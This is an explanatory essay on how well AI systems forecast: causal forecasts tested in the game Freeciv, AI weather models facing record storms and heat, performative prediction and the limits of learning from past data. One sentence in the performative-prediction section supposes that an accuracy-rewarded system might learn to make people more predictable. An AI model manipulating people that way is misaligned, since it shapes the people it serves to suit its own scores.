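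FutureSearch now sells causal forecasts. Its system asks a model to imagine advising someone who is about to make a decision, and to forecast the outcome of each option, including how other people would react. The company says this works when one person makes the decision, supplies the background, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A council voting on a merger, for example, would not meet the first condition. FutureSearch has tested its underlying forecaster, but the only evidence it offers that the causal forecasts are good is its own reading of the model's reasoning.

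Another approach is to build a causal forecast out of many conditional ones. A system could compare futures that differ in who wins the election but match on everything else important, such as the state of the economy and whether the country is at war. Ten yes-or-no facts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to work through but not for an AI system. Alexander writes that at least one company does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

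The system also has to choose the right facts to match. If it compared only futures with the same tax rates, it would miss any effect that a new government had by changing taxes. This is the same mistake as adjusting for how severe a patient's illness is when the treatment caused that severity.

### Replaying history in a game

AI's success at ordinary forecasting may not carry over to conditional questions. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, tested this in about late 2025 and found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions. The models didn't seem to fully understand the questions. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions, but expected it to improve gradually.

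Causal forecasts are harder to score, because history happens only once. The institute therefore uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which several civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a forecaster reads a report on a game after 60 turns and answers questions about later turns, such as how many cities a civilisation will have. To test causal forecasts, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, let the computer play on, and score the forecasts against what happens.

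They have tried two changes so far, making a civilisation a republic and giving it 500 gold. To measure whether a model understood the change, they compared its forecasts before and after it heard about it:

gain = error of the original forecast − error of the revised forecast

Both forecasts are scored on the changed game. Information about the change made all nine models' forecasts somewhat more accurate on average. The average gain was between 0.029 and 0.057 for the republic and between 0.013 and 0.062 for the gold.

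A separate test of Claude Opus 4.5 suggests the opposite. Its Brier score was 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added an "if" that changed nothing. When the "if" was the switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50 percent. The worse score was evidently due to the change of government rather than the word "if". Lee and colleagues call these tests demonstrations, and the tests are too small to show how good AI is at causal forecasting.

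The models weren't very good at ordinary forecasts of the game either. The best of the nine, GPT-5.1, had an average Brier score of 0.220. The models could read the reports almost perfectly, so the difficulty was predicting what would happen next. All nine are now at least a year old, and the best current systems may do much better.

One replay is also a noisy measure of an effect. Suppose a civilisation survives in 60 of 100 replays with the extra gold and in 50 of 100 without it. The difference is 10 percentage points, but its standard error is about 7, so the gold may have had no effect. With 1,000 replays of each version, the standard error falls to about 2. Lee and colleagues propose running each game many times, which takes little compute, and scoring forecasts against how often an event occurs.

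### Does success follow the data?

How well AI predicts the effects of an intervention depends on more than the number of experiments it can learn from. CellGemma's training covered nearly 16,000 interventions on cells, while Kolluri and colleagues had 210 experiments on people. Yet predictions about cells only recently became more accurate than guessing an average, and GPT-4 could predict the results of many experiments on people without any special training.

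Language models probably have an advantage in predicting how people will react because so much of their training text describes such reactions. The questions about people are also easier because there are only a few possible answers to whether a message will raise or lower support, whereas a prediction about a cell has to cover thousands of genes. The scores therefore can't be compared directly.

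Experimental data improves predictions within each field. Experiments on one cell line improved predictions for another, while data on undisturbed cells barely helped. Past social experiments likewise improved predictions of new ones. But the experiments have to cover relevant circumstances. The Virtual Cell Challenge teams had data on nearly every gene they were asked about, but their models still missed much of what was different about the new cells.

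Policies have the least experimental data. Governments can test a reminder letter or a cash payment on randomly chosen people, but they can't randomly assign election results. Researchers can run any number of experiments in the strategy game Freeciv, but the results are only about the game. Alexander suggests that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting might be similar in Freeciv and the real world, which would make the game useful for measuring it. But the game's computer-controlled rulers follow fixed rules, while real governments change their plans when they see what others are doing.

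The town council could send two versions of a letter about its hospital to randomly chosen residents and find out within weeks whether a model had predicted their reactions, but it can't test a prediction about the merger this way.

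## What happens when the future does not resemble the past?

The council could study how earlier hospital mergers turned out, but this would help only if its own merger resembled them. Every machine-learning prediction depends on some resemblance between old cases and new ones. A theorem describes how much a model's error can grow when the resemblance is poor, and weather forecasting shows what happens in practice.

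### A ceiling on the error

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on its present users' email and gives it to a new user, who gets different email. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on the filter's error for the new user:

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + difference between old and new cases + error of the best single model for both

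In symbols, with S for the old cases, T for the new ones and h for the model,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Any two filters that the training method could produce disagree about some share of the old messages and some share of the new ones, and ½ d is the largest gap between those two shares for any pair. λ is the lowest sum of the old and new error rates that any one filter could achieve. Estimating d from a limited sample adds another term, which shrinks as the sample grows. If the filter gets 2 percent of the old messages wrong, and ½ d is 10 percent and λ is 3 percent, then it will get at most 2 + 10 + 3 = 15 percent of the new user's messages wrong.

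The company can estimate d from the messages alone, but to estimate λ it must know which of the new user's messages are spam. This matters when the labels change. If the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped, the pictures stay the same, so d is zero. But any model that labels a picture correctly under one labeling gets it wrong under the other, so its two error rates add up to 100 percent. That makes λ 100 percent, and the theorem then allows any error rate on the new labels.

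The limit is often too loose to be useful, even when the labels stay the same. A large neural network is so flexible that there may be two versions of it that agree on every old message and disagree on every new one. In that case ½ d is 100 percent, even though the filter in use might work well. A high limit therefore doesn't show that a model will fail, and it usually takes an experiment to find out whether it will.

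### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather is good for such experiments because there are decades of records and researchers can check each forecast within days. Traditional forecasts use the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move. AI weather models learn from past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere, usually six hours ahead. They match or beat the physics-based models on ordinary days and run far faster.

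Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether an AI weather model could predict a storm stronger than any in its training data. They trained one group of copies of the FourCastNet model on all the weather data from 1979 to 2015. For a second group, they removed every moment when a tropical cyclone of about Category 3 or above was active, which was a quarter of the data. For a third, they removed a random quarter but kept the strong cyclones. They then tested all three groups on 20 Category 5 storms from later years.

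One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds sped up by 85 miles an hour in a single day in 2023. The lower the pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm, and in these data Category 5 begins at about 970 hectopascals. Nearly all the forecasts from the first and third groups fell below 970. The models that had never trained on a strong cyclone predicted a much weaker storm, with the pressure above 980 for all five days.

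Even when the researchers started these models from a cyclone that was already stronger than any in their training data, the models predicted that it would weaken. Yet they forecast the storms' tracks and the world's ordinary weather about as well as the other models did, so the failure didn't show in their average scores.

The models did better when the training data lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean. Models trained without strong storms in the western Pacific, but with those in the Atlantic, predicted that Pacific storms would intensify, and many of the forecasts reached Category 5. On three of the 13 Pacific storms, they did about as well as models trained on all the data. Strong storms outside the tropics reach equally low pressures, but they had not helped the models in the same way, probably because a different physical process drives them.

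### Record rain in Dubai

In April 2024, an average of 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours over the area around Dubai. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, although the most in their training data for that area was 33.

In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) think the models learned this from similar storms elsewhere, many of which had brought as much rain or more. To test this, they trained GraphCast further on altered records in which similar storms outside Dubai never brought more than 30 millimetres of rain. The new version still predicted the right winds and pressure over Dubai, but only slightly more than 30 millimetres of rain.

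This shows that GraphCast's forecast for Dubai depends on storms elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the model can't extrapolate from light rain to heavy rain, because it was trained on altered records that falsely showed such storms never bringing heavy rain. But GraphCast also underestimated five of the heaviest rainstorms from 2020 to 2023. It predicted between 30 and 60 millimetres for storms that each brought at least 90, though its training data included a similar storm with 126. A model can evidently underestimate events that are rare but not unprecedented.

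Whether an event is new therefore depends on what it is compared with. Dubai's rain was unprecedented for the city, but storms of the same type had produced similar rain elsewhere, and the models could use that similarity.

### Are AI models worse at records?

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2020 when the temperature or wind at some place on land broke its record for that month. There were 162,751 heat records alone, counting each grid cell and time separately. GraphCast and another AI model, FuXi, predicted temperature better overall than Europe's leading physics-based model, but they did worse on the records. The further a temperature rose above the old record, the more the AI models underestimated it, as if their forecasts were capped near the highest value in their training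 data.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison was unfair. The AI models compared each give a single number, and their training rewards them for predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 20 percent chance of 40°C tomorrow and an 80 percent chance of 34°C, such a model should forecast 35.2°C. If the temperature reaches 40°C, that forecast will be nearly five degrees too low, even if the model had the odds exactly right. A single run of a physics-based model simulates one possible day instead of an average, so it can forecast 40°C.

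Wessel and colleagues therefore compared systems that produce many possible forecasts. In forecasts of 2022 heat records made three days ahead, two AI systems, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, had Brier scores 24 and 21 percent better than that of the European physics-based system. The physics-based system completely missed 39 to 45 percent of the records, with all 50 of its forecasts too low. WeatherNext 2 missed 9 to 17 percent. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based system's misses to about the same level, but the corrected system predicted roughly 39 percent more records than occurred.

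The result depends partly on which reconstruction of the weather is used. Two standard reconstructions of 2022 contain about 620,000 and 800,000 heat records, and only about 320,000 are in both. The AI systems clearly did better on one reconstruction, but the results on the other were mixed. They also did better when tested against readings from 5,778 weather stations, but by smaller margins.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, reached a similar conclusion about the older, single-number models. After converting each model's forecasts into probabilities, they found that GraphCast and FuXi were usually more informative than the physics-based model, even about record-breaking events.

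Zhang's group expected models that give probabilities to have the same trouble with records, since they learn from the same history. That now looks wrong for heat. But the cyclone result still holds, because a heat record at one place is less of a departure from the data than a storm stronger than any in it. A July day at 40°C was new to London in 2022 but ordinary in southern Spain. Wessel and colleagues also tested only one year and one kind of weather, and they don't claim that AI models can extrapolate.

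### Better data and hybrid forecasts

Recent AI models are better at predicting where cyclones will go than how strong they will be. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the best AI model located about 90 percent of 41 cyclones in 2025 more accurately than the European physics-based system, but tended to underestimate their strongest winds.

Part of the problem was the training data, which describe the atmosphere on a grid too coarse to show a cyclone's peak winds. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, added a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones to the training. The resulting model's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the European system. Its wind forecasts were also more accurate than those of a specialised American physics-based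 model. The added data gave the model examples it had lacked, so this success doesn't show that it can predict storms unlike those in its training data.

Physics-based models are still useful. When Alet and colleagues added their AI model to the average of several models that American forecasters use, track forecasts improved by 28 percent and wind speed forecasts by 6 percent. At longer range, the original average still predicted wind speed better than the AI model alone.

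Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, combined the two approaches inside one forecast. Their system runs the physics-based model but keeps pulling its largest weather patterns, those more than 2,000 km across, towards an AI forecast:

rate of change = what physics predicts − (physics value − AI value) / 12 hours

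If the physics-based model is 1.2°C warmer than the AI forecast over a large region, the hybrid cools that region by 0.1°C an hour. The physics-based model still calculates smaller features, such as the core of a cyclone. In the tropics, the hybrid's forecasts of large-scale weather stayed accurate up to a day and a half longer than the physics-based model's. It also predicted cyclone tracks better and kept storm strengths realistic.

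Another remedy is to make artificial examples. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) slightly changed the starting conditions in a simulation of Hurricane Fiona, which went north over the Atlantic in 2022. The simulated storm turned west, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and became more intense than Sandy. They suggest using such storms as training data. However, a model trained on simulated storms will also learn the simulator's mistakes, which are hardest to detect for storms that nobody has observed.

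### Forecasts that change what they predict

A hurricane doesn't respond to its forecast, but drivers respond to traffic forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, review the mathematics of predictions that affect their own outcomes, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought into machine learning in 2020. Ordinary training looks for the model θ with the lowest average error, or risk, on data from a fixed source D. If using the model changes the data, D depends on θ, and the quantity to minimise becomes

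performative risk = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Suppose a traffic app predicts how long a back road will take. The road takes 10 minutes when empty and one minute more for every 50 cars, and if the app predicts p minutes, 1,000 − 25p drivers will choose it. The actual time is then

R(p) = 10 + (1,000 − 25p) / 50 = 30 − p/2

If the app predicts 10 minutes, 750 drivers take the road and the trip takes 25. If the app learns from this and predicts 25 the next day, only 375 drivers take the road and the trip takes 17.5. Repeating this gives trips of 21.25 minutes, then about 19.4, and the forecasts approach 20. When the app predicts 20 minutes, 500 drivers take the road and the trip takes 20 minutes, as predicted.

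Suppose drivers react twice as strongly, so that 1,500 − 50p of them take the road and the trip takes R(p) = 40 − p minutes. A forecast of 10 minutes then produces a 30-minute trip, and a forecast of 30 produces a 10-minute one. An app that always predicts yesterday's time will alternate between these two forecasts forever, although a forecast of 20 would still come true.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this. Retraining settles on a stable model if

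ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, β measures how much the training signal changes when the data change, and γ measures how sharply curved the loss is around its minimum. In the traffic example with squared error, γ/β is 1, and ε is ½ for the calmer drivers and 1 for the others. The theorem also requires a well-behaved loss function, which large neural networks generally don't have.

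The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem made economic forecasting impossible, because a trusted forecast would change the economy. But in 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will come true even after everyone has heard it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) adds that there is always an efficient way to find forecasts that remain calibrated while influencing events.

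An accurate forecast can still do harm. If a trusted system forecasts a 95 percent chance that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If the system forecasts a 2 percent chance for the same bank, they may leave their money in and the bank will survive. Both forecasts could be well calibrated, so the forecaster can't use accuracy to choose which to publish. A system rewarded only for accuracy might also learn to make people more predictable, much as the streaming service would gain by changing its customer's taste.

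### Lucas's argument about policy

People also respond to policies, so past data can be misleading even when nobody publishes a forecast. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in economic data depend on what people expect, and that a new policy changes those expectations.

For example, suppose that unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected:

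unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

In an economy where people have always expected 2 percent inflation, unemployment might have been 6 percent when inflation was 2 percent and 5 percent when inflation was 4 percent. A model trained on this data would predict that permanently raising inflation to 6 percent would cut unemployment to 4 percent. But once people came to expect 6 percent inflation, unemployment would return to 6 percent.

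An experiment might not reveal the mistake. A government that raised inflation for a few months would see unemployment fall, because people would not yet expect the higher rate. To predict the lasting effect, a model has to represent how people form expectations. Lucas's argument is a reason to be careful with predictions about a hospital merger, since doctors, patients and neighbouring hospitals may all change their plans. But the argument doesn't show how much a particular policy will change behaviour, and some changes may be small.

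### Why forecasters underestimated AI

AI progress has been a hard test of whether people and machines can forecast something new. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they passed $100 billion by July. Todd expected faster progress than most, but he still predicted that AI would score only 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, and it had reached 94 percent by September.

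AI forecasters did no better than human ones. Alexander writes that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. In November, AI was used to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

Alexander also reports that some experts don't think these misses need explaining. Good forecasters will sometimes be wrong, and the misses are not independent. If AI improves faster than expected, forecasts of its revenue, benchmark scores and mathematical results will all be too low, so a long list of misses may largely result from one mistake.

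Another defence is that the usual method of starting from a base rate would have worked if forecasters had applied it properly. That depends on which base rate they used. Mathematicians had solved one Millennium Problem in the 26 years since the list came out, or about 4 percent a year, which is close to the forecast of 5 percent. But that rate comes from people working without today's AI. A rate based on how quickly AI had been improving would have led to a higher forecast.

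Even extending a trend could give too low a forecast, though. METR's time horizons for software tasks had been doubling every seven months. Extending that trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes in early 2025 gives 50 × 2^(12/7) minutes a year later, or just under three hours. METR's estimate in February 2026 was 14.5 hours, and even the bottom of its confidence interval was six. Extending the trend would still have been more accurate than assuming little change, so the base-rate defence is partly right. But Metaculus tells forecasting bots to give extra weight to the status quo, which is good advice for most elections and wars but may be bad advice for a field that is speeding up.

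### Is there a limit in principle?

There are arguments that no system that learns from past data could predict something truly new. The most general comes from the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Suppose a machine prints 0, 1, 0, 1. One learner predicts that it will keep alternating, and another predicts that it will stop alternating. If every possible continuation is equally likely, both will be right equally often. Wolpert proved that if all possible patterns are equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on average on cases they haven't seen.

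But the world isn't a random choice from all possible patterns. Planets keep to their orbits, and a storm that forms over one ocean works much like a storm over another. The theorem shows that a learner, whether a person or a machine, must make assumptions about the world. The laws of physics built into a weather model are one such assumption, and they allow it to simulate a storm stronger than any on record.

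The philosopher Karl Popper made a narrower argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on future discoveries and nobody can know a discovery before making it. This is convincing about the content of a discovery, since someone who could describe the proof of a theorem in full would already have proved it. But a forecaster can predict that somebody will prove it within five years, or that solar panels will get cheaper, without knowing how. Popper's argument therefore leaves room for many useful forecasts, and it too applies to human forecasters.

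Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that people have an advantage over AI. They think AI learns by finding patterns in existing data, whereas people can believe something that the data don't yet support and look for new evidence. One of their examples is the Wright brothers. Around 1900, the record of failed attempts gave little reason to expect powered flight. But the brothers had a theory of which problems they needed to solve, and they used it to decide what to build and measure.

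The weather experiments partly support this view. Models trained only on past data failed to predict storms beyond that data, while a model that starts from physical theory doesn't have the same limit. However, a system trained to predict can also write down a theory. Language models in the Schema harness wrote the rules of unfamiliar games as programs and tested them with new moves. GPT-6 Astra found working fixes for some of the simulated greenhouses by choosing its own experiments, and AI has proved theorems whose proofs were not in any existing data.

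Most of those successes began with a problem somebody else had chosen. The Wright brothers picked a problem that many experts considered hopeless, and there is less evidence that AI can choose such problems well. In Epoch AI's tests, models tended to reuse existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings. That weakness could disappear as models improve, and most people don't make discoveries like the Wright brothers' either.

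### Learning after training

A model that can't prepare for everything could keep learning while it works. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and his former student Javed argue for what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains so many other agents. Every model of the world is therefore a rough approximation, and an agent should keep adjusting its model to the part of the world it is in.

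They don't think simulated data can replace this. Javed gives the example of a drone that finds its way by echoes, as a bat does. Experts would have to work out how to build a simulation before the drone could train in it, but the drone could instead learn from its own flights. The interviewer objected that self-driving car companies have trained successfully in simulators. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to keep correcting those simulators, and that an agent should learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

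The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on something new loses what it learned before. Sutton calls this "totally curable" and points to continual backprop, a method he helped develop. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way, so they have a stake in the claim. A model that keeps learning also gradually diverges from the version its developers tested, so it is harder to know whether it is still safe.

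Most companies rely on other methods. One is retrieval, in which the model looks up recent information, as forecasting systems do when they search the news. Retrieval supplies new facts, but the model still interprets them using what it learned in training. The weather models trained without strong cyclones had accurate data on the storm they were forecasting and still predicted that it would weaken.

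Another method is to give the model a long context, meaning a large amount of text, including its own notes, that it can consult while it works. In MazeBench, this let an agent use a rule about ice some 25,000 actions after discovering it. Sutton objects that the model's weights never change, but the big world hypothesis doesn't show that new knowledge has to be stored in the weights. A rule about ice is easy to write down, but instructions for adjusting to a worn motor would be much harder. Epoch AI also saw little sign that models got better at a complicated board game by playing it repeatedly.

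Companies can also retrain their models often. Alet and colleagues retrained their cyclone model for each test year, using data through the end of the previous year. Frequent retraining works well when the world changes slowly and outcomes soon become known. It works less well for rare events, because a model can't learn from a new kind of storm until one has happened.
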